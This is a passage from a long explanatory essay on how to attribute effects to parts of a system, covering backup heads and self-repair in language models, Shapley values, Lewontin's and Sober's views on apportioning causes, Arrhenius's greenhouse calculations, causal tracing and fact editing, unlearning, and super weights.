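Two smoke alarms that both sound during a fire overlap passively, because the second makes the same noise whether or not the first is working. A standby alarm, by contrast, sounds only if the first one fails, so disconnecting the first changes the standby's output. In either case, disconnecting the first alarm doesn't affect whether people wake.

Researchers can tell the two cases apart by removing the first part while freezing the second at the value it had in the intact system. An alarm frozen at "sounding" still wakes the household, but one frozen at "silent" does not. When Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads after removing the name movers, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The full drop was therefore about 0.85, and the change in the backup heads had hidden two-thirds of it.

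Schmidt and colleagues held the climate fixed and changed only the absorber they removed. In their calculations, taking out the water vapour lets more heat reach the carbon dioxide, but it does not alter the amount of carbon dioxide or the wavelengths it absorbs. A real atmosphere would respond to the removal. In *Water vapour*, an earlier post on the RealClimate blog, Gavin (2005) removed all the water from the air of a climate model, let the model run, and found that 90 per cent of the water had returned after 14 days.

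Some apparent repair in a network comes from rescaling and needs no backup. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If a head pushes the stream in the same direction as the other components, removing it shortens the stream, and dividing by the smaller number enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing the head shortens the stream by 2 per cent. The remaining 9.5 grows to about 9.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as a rough guide, and elsewhere they describe it as a share of the self-repair instead.

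Apparent repair can also occur when a later part was already opposing the removed one. Suppose one part adds 1.0 to the answer's logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first part also removes the later part's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70 per cent repair, but no other part has taken over the missing part's function.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that standing opposition of this kind explains self-repair in general. They tested this by weakening a signal in steps instead of removing it. A standby part should do nothing until the signal is nearly gone and then respond sharply, while a part with a fixed response should change in proportion to the signal. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later directions they examined responded roughly linearly. For the typical direction, a line fitted to the responses at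 three doses predicted those at two others to within 9 per cent of the full range. Of the 68 directions, 52 worked against the signal and 16 passed it on.

Results from other models partly agree. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even with nothing ablated. Scaling the earlier layer's output up or down changed the correction almost in proportion. But GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the best-known backup heads, which are in GPT-2.

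Those heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they are also not simply the dormant spares that Gong and colleagues describe. Their contribution rose gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. Rushing and Nanda add that the backups also copy names in ordinary text. These findings fit Ahmad and colleagues' account better than the idea that the backups switch on when the name movers are removed. In Ahmad and colleagues' own test on GPT-2, however, only seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a straight line.

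Both processes can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one after another. The backup heads contributed more, and the heads that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less and less, until almost no suppression remained by the tenth removal. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups did not make the backups contribute more, so the loss of that input alone does not explain the increase.

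McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the parts that compensate after its removal. That depends on whether someone wants to know what the layer contributed to the network's answer or what would happen if a developer deleted it. A layer with a direct effect of 1.0 and a total effect of 0.3 contributed 1.0 to the answer, but deleting it should change the answer by only 0.3.

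### Shapley values for neurons and heads

Calculating a Shapley value exactly requires measuring every combination of components, which takes 255 runs for 8 components and about 4.3 billion for 32. The 12 heads in a single layer of GPT-2 small have 4,096 combinations (*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy*, 2026), and all 144 heads in the model have about 2 × 10⁴³.

Researchers therefore sample random orders, add the components one by one in each order, and average each component's contribution. With 144 heads, 100 orders take 14,400 runs per prompt. If a head's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its average will have a standard error of 1 point. Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) averages effects over many combinations to find the neurons responsible for a behaviour. *SHAPE* (2026) adapts the idea to models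 in which only a few of many sub-networks, or *experts*, process each token, and uses the results to decide which experts to delete.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis* takes a different shortcut and ignores interactions among three or more heads. Each head gets its effect alone plus half of its interaction with every other head:

φᵢ ≈ E(i) + ½ Σⱼ [E(i and j) − E(i) − E(j)]

with E measured from zero. For 12 heads this needs 78 measurements instead of 4,096. On the greenhouse figures it does fairly well, giving 48.3 for water vapour, 23.3 for clouds, 17.7 for carbon dioxide and 6.1 for the rest. The total is 95.4 instead of 100, because the formula subtracts too much wherever three or more absorbers overlap.

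The shortcut fails badly when components are strongly redundant. If any one of three heads can produce a failure, each has an effect of 1 on its own and an interaction of −1 with each of the others. The formula gives each head 1 − ½ × 2 = 0, but its true Shapley value is 1/3.

Sampling avoids this error, but many of the sampled combinations leave out most of the network, and a language model with most of its heads missing may produce nonsense. A head's average contribution then includes its effects in broken models as well as in working ones. Schmidt and colleagues did not have this problem, because a radiation code can calculate how much carbon dioxide absorbs in otherwise transparent air as reliably as in real air.

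### When "how much?" has no answer

Some philosophers and biologists doubt that an effect can always be divided among its causes, even in principle. The American geneticist Richard Lewontin made the case in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), an attack on attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. If two people lay bricks, he argued, one can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, one can't work out each person's share of the wall by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

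Lewontin also argued that statistics on variation do not fill the gap, because they describe only the population studied. When different seeds grow in identical soil, all the differences in height come from the genes. None do when identical seeds grow in different soils, even though genes and soil act on a plant in the same way in both cases.

The philosopher Elliott Sober refined the point in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). When gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, physicists can work out how much each contributes, because the accelerations due to each force separately add up to the actual acceleration. The height of a single plant can't be divided this way, even if researchers find that better seeds and better soil each add a fixed number of centimetres. Those figures explain why one plant is taller than another, but they don't divide up the whole height of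 either, since a seed without an environment would not grow at all.

In neural networks, the effects of some components add up, while others depend on each other. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so their direct effects on a logit add up as long as the final rescaling stays fixed. But suppose a model repeats a user's mistake because one head carries the user's claim forward and a later neuron turns it into agreement. The repeated mistake depends on both steps together, so it can't be divided into an amount due to the head and an amount due to the neuron.

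The Shapley value gives an answer even here. The mixer and the bricklayer are each necessary, so each gets half. This is a reasonable way to divide their pay, but it has a weakness as an account of what caused the wall. The equal split comes from the rule that interchangeable components get equal shares, not from any fact about mortar or bricks. If a labourer who carries the bricks is added and is equally necessary, the mixer's share drops from a half to a third, although the mixer does the same work. Researchers would change the shares in a network in the same way if they counted attention heads separately instead of counting whole layers.

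The same objection applies to the greenhouse shares, but it makes little difference there. Treating water vapour and clouds as a single component, "water", raises carbon dioxide's Shapley value from 18.8 to 19.2 per cent. Carbon dioxide adds between 14.0 and 24.6 per cent, depending on the order in which the four groups are added, so any rule that averages over orders gives a figure in that range. With two redundant heads, the range runs from zero to the whole effect, so a head's share depends almost entirely on which rule is used.

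Lewontin's complaint about populations also applies here. Carbon dioxide's share of the greenhouse effect is 19 per cent under average cloud cover and 24 per cent under clear skies, and an attention head's share of a failure will similarly depend on which prompts the researcher chose. The Shapley value does not remove this dependence, so researchers need to report the conditions along with the share.

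### Causes that removal tests miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) considers the problem from the perspective of a researcher searching for causes. Most tests on networks assume that an effect would not have happened without its cause. Philosophers have known for decades that this assumption fails for redundant causes such as the two smoke alarms. In a classic example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it together. Neither rock counts as a cause under the usual test, because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had been thrown.

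Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Philosophers call this *preemption*, and Mueller counts backup heads as an example. He expects a single ablation to find the first cause and miss the backup, but if the backup compensated fully, the ablation would miss both. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers reveals their effect only because the margin falls by 0.28.

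The Shapley value works well when the rocks hit together, since it gives Suzy and Billy half the credit each. It also gives them half each when Billy's rock misses, because it uses only the effect of each combination of throws, and those effects are the same in both cases. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, and so would the pair. Finding out that only Suzy's rock broke it requires looking at what happened when both threw. In a network, that means measuring direct effects in the intact model.

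Mueller's other difficulty concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker, who would have been fine without it. The Shapley value does better than a simple removal test, in which taking away the boulder makes no difference to survival. If the boulder is added first, the hiker dies, and if it is added after the ducking, nothing changes, so its average contribution is minus a half. Ducking gets plus a half. These values fit the story, but calculating them requires cases in which the hiker ducks without a boulder and stands still in front of one.

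An early step in a network's calculation can affect later steps without noticeably affecting the output. Earlier work had traced how the small model Pythia-70M continues a numbered list, and found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing seemed to feed into this feature, because the search had kept only parts with a noticeable effect on the final output. Mueller repeated the search, looking instead for parts that affected the feature's activity. He found detectors for particular numbers, which fed detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for rising sequences.

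Mueller, like Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends testing both removal and addition to catch redundant causes. Both tests miss a part that works only with a partner if another pair can do the same job, because neither removing that part nor adding it alone changes anything. To find such parts, researchers have to test sets of parts, and they cannot test every set. Gong and colleagues' method makes the search manageable by starting from a part researchers already suspect, but it cannot start if every member of a redundant group looks harmless alone.

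How often such groups occur is uncertain. When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had shown a case in a large language model where several parts acted at once and each was sufficient to produce the whole effect. He thought the effects of parts with the same job would more often add together, so that removing any one part would have a measurable effect. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because researchers usually look for parts by ablating them one at a time, which would miss a group whose members are each sufficient.

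## From the effect of a component to the behaviour of the whole system

Schmidt and colleagues held the climate fixed when they worked out that carbon dioxide accounts for 19 per cent of the greenhouse effect. Their figure doesn't show how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The Swedish physical chemist Svante Arrhenius built the first model that could be used to calculate this warming.

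### Arrhenius's calculation

Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. His colleagues in the Stockholm Physics Society had been arguing about their cause, and he suspected that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air had changed. Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, reports that the project took Arrhenius about a year and between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations.

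In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), Arrhenius explains that the proper experiment would measure how much heat from a body at 15 °C, about as warm as the ground, passes through the quantities of carbon dioxide and water vapour found in the atmosphere. Nobody had done this, and he could not afford the apparatus. He instead used measurements by the American astronomer Samuel Langley, who had measured the heat arriving from the full moon and split it into 21 groups of rays with a rock-salt prism. When the moon is low, its rays cross more air, and therefore more carbon dioxide, than when it is high. On a damp night they also cross more water vapour. Langley's 24 series of observations thus recorded the effect of many different amounts of the two gases.

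For each group of rays, Arrhenius's method amounts to fitting the equation

log I = log I₀ + K log x + W log y

Here I is the intensity that arrives, and K and W are the amounts of carbon dioxide and water vapour along the path, where one unit is roughly the amount a vertical ray crosses. The coefficients x and y are the fractions of the heat that one unit of each gas lets through. Three good observations would have been enough to find the three unknowns, but Langley's readings were irregular, and in many cases more heat arrived through more gas. Arrhenius corrected for differences between observing periods and found the best fit to all the data. Three of the 42 coefficients still implied that a gas strengthened the rays passing through it, which is impossible, so he set the absorption to zero in those cases and recalculated the other gas's coefficient.

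Arrhenius argued that worthless data would have produced about as many impossible coefficients as possible ones. This is good evidence that something along the path absorbed the heat, but not that he had divided the absorption correctly between the gases. A low moon increases K and W together, so the fit could easily attribute one gas's absorption to the other. Arrhenius suspected this had happened for some rays. At a wavelength of 8.7 micrometres, his coefficient implies that one unit of carbon dioxide stops 58 per cent of the heat, although the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström had found no noticeable absorption there in the laboratory. Ångström was right, since carbon dioxide absorbs strongly near 4.3 and 15 micrometres but hardly at all at 8.7.

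Arrhenius then calculated temperature from absorption. He treated the air as a single layer that absorbs a fraction β of the heat from the ground and radiates heat upwards and downwards. For bare land, his heat balance makes the ground's temperature in kelvin proportional to (2 − β)^(−1/4). He estimated the average β at 0.785. If β rises to 0.80, ground at 288 K warms by 0.9 °C.

He repeated this calculation for every ten degrees of latitude and every season, using temperature charts and about 780 measurements of humidity. He also accounted for changes in water vapour by assuming that *relative humidity*, the amount of vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold, stays constant. Extra carbon dioxide then warms the air, the warmer air holds more vapour, and the vapour raises β again. He recalculated the temperature with the new β, and one further round was usually enough.

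Arrhenius gave results for five levels of carbon dioxide. The last two columns below are not his. One averages his figures by area, and the other shows the predictions of a logarithmic rule fitted to his result for a doubling.

| Carbon dioxide (1896 = 1) | Yearly change, by latitude (°C) | Average by area (°C) | Logarithmic rule (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −3.02 to −3.37 | −3.2 | −3.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.15 to 3.70 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
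| 2 | 4.95 to 6.05 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2.5 | 6.42 to 7.95 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 7.30 to 9.30 | 8.3 | 8.6 |

Arrhenius noticed that the temperature rises by nearly the same amount each time carbon dioxide is multiplied by the same factor. He warned that this rule held only in the range he had investigated, and that his results for a doubling or more were extrapolations from Langley's data.

Arrhenius's figure for a doubling is too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated the warming at about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The real gap is wider, because the modern figure includes changes in clouds and snow, which Arrhenius left out of his table. The logarithmic rule has held up better than the coefficients behind it, though it holds for a different reason, which is the even spread of absorption strengths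 that Romps and colleagues describe.

He also calculated that for an ice age 4 to 5 °C colder, carbon dioxide would have to fall to between 0.55 and 0.62 of its level in his day. Air trapped in polar ice has since shown that the concentration fell to about 180 parts per million in the ice ages, which is 0.64 of the 280 parts per million typical of warm periods. But at 3 °C per doubling, that fall would cool the Earth by only about 1.9 °C, so it was not the whole cause of the cooling.

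### Ångström's objection

In 1900 Ångström published an experiment that seemed to show that extra carbon dioxide could hardly matter. His assistant, Koch, sent heat through a tube that held somewhat less carbon dioxide than a ray crosses between the ground and space. When Koch removed a third of the gas, the absorption changed by no more than 0.4 per cent. Ångström concluded that the gas already absorbed nearly all the heat it could. He also argued that water vapour absorbs at many of the same wavelengths. According to Crawford, Ångström also severely criticised Langley's data and Arrhenius's use of them.

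Koch's measurement was broadly sound, since absorption by carbon dioxide is saturated at the centre of its main band. But he measured how much heat passes straight through a tube of the gas, while the Earth's temperature depends on how much heat leaves the top of the atmosphere. Air absorbs heat and radiates it again many times before the heat escapes to space.

Suppose a single sheet of air lets sunlight through but absorbs all the heat from the ground. The Earth takes in 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so the sheet must send 240 watts to space, and it sends another 240 down. The ground therefore receives 480 watts and has to be at 30 °C to radiate that much. With a second sheet beneath the first, the upper sheet still sends 240 watts each way, but the lower one has to send 480 each way. The ground then receives 720 watts, which brings it to about 63 °C. Koch would have found no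 difference between one sheet and two, because one sheet already absorbs all the ground's heat. The real ground stays much cooler than this, partly because rising air also carries heat away from it.

In the real atmosphere, heat at a given wavelength escapes to space from the height above which little absorbing gas remains. Adding carbon dioxide raises that height. Through most of the lower atmosphere, air gets colder by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, and colder air radiates less. The Earth then loses less heat than it receives and warms until the two balance again. Doubling the carbon dioxide reduces the escaping heat by about 4 watts per square metre. A body at 255 K radiates about 3.8 watts more per square metre for each degree it warms, so the Earth must warm by about 1.1 °C to restore the balance, if nothing else changes. The doubling has the same effect as raising the average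 level from which heat escapes by about 160 metres.

This also weakens Ångström's argument about water vapour. The air high up is cold and dry, so water vapour masks less of carbon dioxide's effect there than near the ground. The low pressure also narrows each absorption line, leaving gaps between lines that would overlap in a tube of dense gas. Arrhenius had already estimated that heat escapes from about 15,000 metres up, where carbon dioxide is the main absorber. But he kept that height fixed when he increased the amount of carbon dioxide, so he missed the strongest answer to the objection.

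Later researchers supplied the answer in stages. In 1938 Callendar used newer measurements, which showed that carbon dioxide absorbs at some wavelengths where water vapour absorbs only part of the radiation, and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 2 °C of warming. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used a computer to follow the heat through the atmosphere layer by layer. He found that extra carbon dioxide still caused warming, which he estimated at 3.6 °C for a doubling. Both men calculated the warming from the heat balance at the ground, which is unreliable because the ground also exchanges heat with the air through evaporation and rising currents.

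In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated the heat balance of a whole column of air, including the currents that carry heat upwards. With the amount of water vapour fixed, doubling the carbon dioxide warmed their model by 1.33 °C. When they held relative humidity constant, as Arrhenius had done, it warmed by 2.36 °C.

### Forcing and feedback

Climate scientists call the first disturbance to the heat balance a *forcing*. The missing 4 watts after a doubling of carbon dioxide are one example. A *feedback* is a response to the resulting temperature change that enlarges or reduces it. If the forcing alone would cause a warming of ΔT₀, and feedbacks add a fraction f of the final warming ΔT, then ΔT = ΔT₀ + fΔT, which gives

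ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f)

Manabe and Wetherald's two results imply that f is about 0.44 for water vapour. The total warming is so hard to estimate because a small error in f can change the formula's result considerably. With ΔT₀ at 1.2 °C, raising f from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the warming from 3 °C to 4 °C.

In 2010 climate scientists at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies used this distinction to ask which gases control the greenhouse effect. Water vapour condenses and falls as rain, but carbon dioxide and the minor greenhouse gases do not condense at atmospheric temperatures. These non-condensing gases account for only about a quarter of the effect, and water vapour and clouds account for the rest.

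The NASA team removed that quarter from a climate model and ran it. The average surface temperature fell by 4.6 °C in the first year. After 50 years it had fallen by 34.8 °C, to −21 °C, and only a tenth of the water vapour was left. Sea ice had spread from 4.6 to 46.7 per cent of the Earth's surface. The team simplified the ocean, so the model can't show whether the remaining open water would eventually freeze.

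Part of this cooling comes from increased reflection of sunlight. With more ice and cloud, the model Earth reflected 41.8 per cent of the sunlight instead of about 29. By the σT⁴ formula in the first section, that increase would cool a planet with no greenhouse effect by about 12 °C, which is roughly a third of the drop. The loss of greenhouse warming accounts for the rest.

Water vapour accounts for the largest share of the absorption, but its amount depends on the temperature. When Gavin removed all of it from a model's air, most had returned within two weeks. Carbon dioxide does not return like this, and the excess that people add to the air can last for thousands of years. Its role is similar to that of a thermostat, which controls how much heat the radiators supply without supplying any itself. Water vapour is still the stronger absorber. If something could keep it out of the air permanently,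 the immediate loss of absorption would be nearly three times as large as from removing carbon dioxide.

Most experiments on neural networks measure the equivalent of a forcing. A researcher changes one part for a single run while the weights stay fixed. Later layers may respond through self-repair during that run, but it does not show what would happen if the developer kept the change and trained the model further.

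### Where a network recalls a fact

Researchers who trace a failure to part of a network usually hope to repair it there. The best-studied case is changing a fact that a model has learned. To choose where to make the change, engineers often use *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They ran it three times:

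- In the clean run, they saved all the internal values.
- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", so the model usually lost the answer.
- In the restored run, they kept the noise but put one saved value back.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures how much that value helps to recover the fact. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At this position, restoring the contributions of neurons recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

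Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts in the middle layers. They treated a layer's second weight matrix W as a store that turns a key k, which identifies the subject, into a value v, which holds what the model knows about it, so that Wk = v. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they searched for a value v* that produces "Paris" and changed the matrix to

W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

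Multiplying this by the Space Needle's key k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarises the keys the layer usually receives, so the change disturbs other facts as little as possible. This method, called ROME, worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, traced each one, and then edited it at several layers. Tracing often pointed to layers well outside the range that engineers normally edit, yet edits inside that range still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result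 raised this to 94.8 per cent.

These percentages make tracing look worse than the experiment justifies, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. This left much of it unexplained, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the editing task used the same noisy prompts as the tracing.

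Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, while an edit can override that information at any point before the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit.

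According to later work, tracing can point to a region but not reliably to a layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layers 16, 12 and 20 with three differently worded prompts. These are only a few examples, but they give an engineer no good reason to choose one of the three layers over the others.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found broader agreement between tracing and editing in models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Both methods pointed to the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject. The two ranges of layers overlapped but did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by measuring which edits worked.

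Well-placed edits succeeded when the answer was one token long, but longer answers often came out wrong. Park and Jo had optimised each edit with every blank empty, but a model writing a longer answer also has to continue when some blanks are already filled. Including these partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance. The standard test set would have hidden the problem, because about 98 per cent of its answers are a single token for LLaDA, one of the models they edited.

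### Making a model forget

Developers sometimes want to remove information from a model completely, such as a private person's email address. This removal is called *unlearning*. It offers a cleaner test of localisation because researchers can first put the information in a known place.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained two models on facts about invented authors. When training on the facts to be forgotten, they updated only a random tenth of the vectors in which neurons are thought to store knowledge. They then applied four unlearning methods either to that tenth or to a different random tenth. Neither choice was reliably better at removing the target facts while keeping the others, and no difference across 16 comparisons came close to statistical significance. Each average rests on only five runs, but no difference exceeded 0.007 on a combined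 score of forgetting and retention that runs from 0 to 1.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, seem to contradict this. They planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of two models, then measured whether existing unlearning methods changed those weights more than other weights. On their scale, 1 means perfect targeting and 0.5 means chance. The best method scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. Even a very simple unlearning procedure scored 0.915 when it was given the locations of the planted details.

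The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues attacked the models by retraining them briefly on other people's details and then asking for each deleted email address 200 times. With two methods, the models again leaked many of the addresses. They leaked some with the best ordinary method and the fewest with the version that targeted the right weights. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, that version did no better than the best ordinary method.

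The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues did not test whether the facts would return after more training. Changing the wrong weights may hide a fact just as well as changing the right ones, but leave it easier to recover. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that existing methods barely change the vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppress them while the model is running, whereas ablating those vectors removes the knowledge.

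Boglioni and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of location, because the version that knew the right weights also used a different training objective from the other methods. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to apply that same objective to an equal number of randomly chosen weights and repeat the attack. Lee and colleagues made this kind of comparison with random weights, but without the attack. Both groups also artificially confined the facts to selected weights, and ordinary training may spread them more widely.

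How researchers locate a fact in a model may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing which parts to change. Changes to the parts that look up a fact held up better against rephrased questions and attempts to relearn it than changes to the parts that most affect the final output. Understanding what a part does can therefore help researchers decide where to intervene, even though a strong effect on the output is a poor guide.

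### Testing a proposed repair

If a developer finds a direction that seems to make a model reveal private phone numbers, evidence that the direction is active during the failure is not enough to predict what removing it will do. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested this on 3,000 questions. For each question, they found directions associated with the answer, pushed the model along them at several strengths, and checked whether the model also got worse at related questions or unrelated tasks. In one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the best kind of direction changed the target without detectable damage in 12.3 per cent of cases, compared with 8.9 per cent for random directions.

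The response to a weak push predicted which cases would succeed much better than measurements of how well a direction represented the answer, which hardly helped. In repeat tests on three models, forecasts based on this response ranked a case in which a given outcome occurred above one in which it didn't about 80 to 83 per cent of the time. The larger pushes were only two and a half to five times as strong as the weak one, so this doesn't guarantee a good forecast for complete removal. The developer could still use a partial removal to discard bad candidates with little effort.

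The developer can then compare this repair with the same repair made elsewhere in the model. If removing an equally important direction elsewhere stops the leaks just as well, the original repair may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that the first direction was the source. The tests should cover rephrased requests, long conversations and answers that spell out the number over several tokens. The repaired model should still provide public phone numbers and handle unrelated tasks.

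To see how the whole system responds, the developer should then train the repaired model on harmless material similar to what it will see in later updates, and measure the leaks again. The developer should also give the same training to a model that was never taught the numbers, because either model may produce a few correct ones by chance. If the repaired model starts revealing numbers and the other does not, the repair had only hidden them.

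Repeated attempts matter as well. If a model reveals a particular number on 1 per cent of attempts, a single request will almost never obtain it, but 200 independent requests have about an 87 per cent chance of obtaining it at least once. A model could therefore pass a test that makes one request per person and still give most of the numbers to anyone who kept asking.

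## Failures traced to a very small part of a network

Changing a single number can ruin a language model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero, and the model began to write gibberish. Its average score on seven standard tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent. As a control, they kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest others, including some that were larger. The average fell only to 69.2 per cent.

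Yu and colleagues call such a number a *super weight*. They also measured *perplexity*, or how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Zeroing the weight raised Llama's perplexity on text from Wikipedia from 5.7 to 1,211. They say that accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but this slightly overstates the drop, since the damaged model still scored 60 per cent on a test with two choices per question.

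### What a super weight does

The weight is in an early layer, where it controls how strongly one neuron writes to one *channel*, a single position in the list of numbers that represents each token. It helps to create a very large value in that channel, which persists through the later layers. Setting the weight to zero shrinks that value by 75 per cent and makes the model assign too much probability to common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81 per cent, while the damaged model's most likely prediction is "the", at 9 per cent.

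To see whether losing the enormous value explained the damage, Yu and colleagues left the weight at zero and put the value back. They report that this recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. But on two of the seven tests, the repaired model's score matches the intact model's to two decimal places, even though its perplexity was still above 700. Those two scores may be copying errors, and without them the recovery is about 31 per cent. By either figure, losing the value accounts for less than half of the lost accuracy.

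Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already studied these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In Llama 2 7B, they found at most four at a time, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while a typical value was 0.2. This model's super weight writes to one of the two channels where these large values appear. The researchers changed the four values in one layer and let the rest of the calculation run.

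| The four values | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 68.95% | 5.47 |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | too large to compute |
| Set to their averages | 68.94% | 5.47 |

This is an extreme case of the difference between zero ablation and mean ablation. The model needs the values to be large, but they carry almost no information about the prompt, since the model works just as well when they are replaced with a constant. A researcher who had only set the four values to zero might have concluded that they held much of what the model had learned.

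### Where the large values come from

In most recent models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. Its output is

z = s(g · h) × (u · h)

where h is the list of inputs, g and u are lists of weights, and s is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If one input channel i has a value x much larger than the rest, the sums are close to gᵢx and uᵢx. When gᵢx is positive, z is therefore close to gᵢuᵢx², so doubling x quadruples the output. A super weight then multiplies this output again.

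Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the process that produces massive activations to a single input channel in each of six models with up to 32 billion weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is channel 894 of 2,048. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that channel, while the other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0. None of the first token's other channels reached 2. Mao and colleagues then fed the layer random numbers. It produced massive activations when they moved the largest number into channel 894, but not when they moved it into either of two other channels. Judging by the weights, nearly all of the channel's effect passes through one neuron, number 1,417.

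Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, had given a similar explanation, but they assumed that s leaves its input almost unchanged for the tokens concerned. Mao and colleagues found this roughly true in only one of their six models. The two explanations differ over what happens in the neurons that receive large negative inputs, but in both, the output grows with the square of the input.

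The large values seem to help attention heads do nothing when they have no useful information to carry between tokens. Before each attention step, the model rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard length. If one or two numbers are in the thousands, the rescaling makes the others negligible, so every token with such values ends up with nearly the same list. A head can then direct its attention to one of these tokens when the others have nothing useful to add. The first token suits this role well because it can attend only to itself, so the early layers treat it much the same in every text.

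Sun, Canziani and colleagues also tested whether a model needs the large values, by training models of 7 billion weights from scratch. In the standard design, the largest value was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. Also rescaling the output of each step lowered the largest value to 520 and the perplexity to 9.8. Replacing the rescaling with a function that limits each number separately gave a largest value of 153 and a perplexity of 10.0. Heads still concentrated their attention on certain tokens in both altered designs. So language models can be trained to work without massive activations, although a model that has learned to rely on them cannot do without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not report zeroing individual weights in the altered models, so those models could still have a critical weight of another kind.

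### How common super weights are

Language models were extremely dependent on a few weights even before today's chatbots. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling fewer than 0.001 per cent of the weights in BERT, an early Google language model, badly degraded it, while disabling the same number of random weights had almost no effect.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. The last column gives results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing gets about 25 per cent right.

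| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
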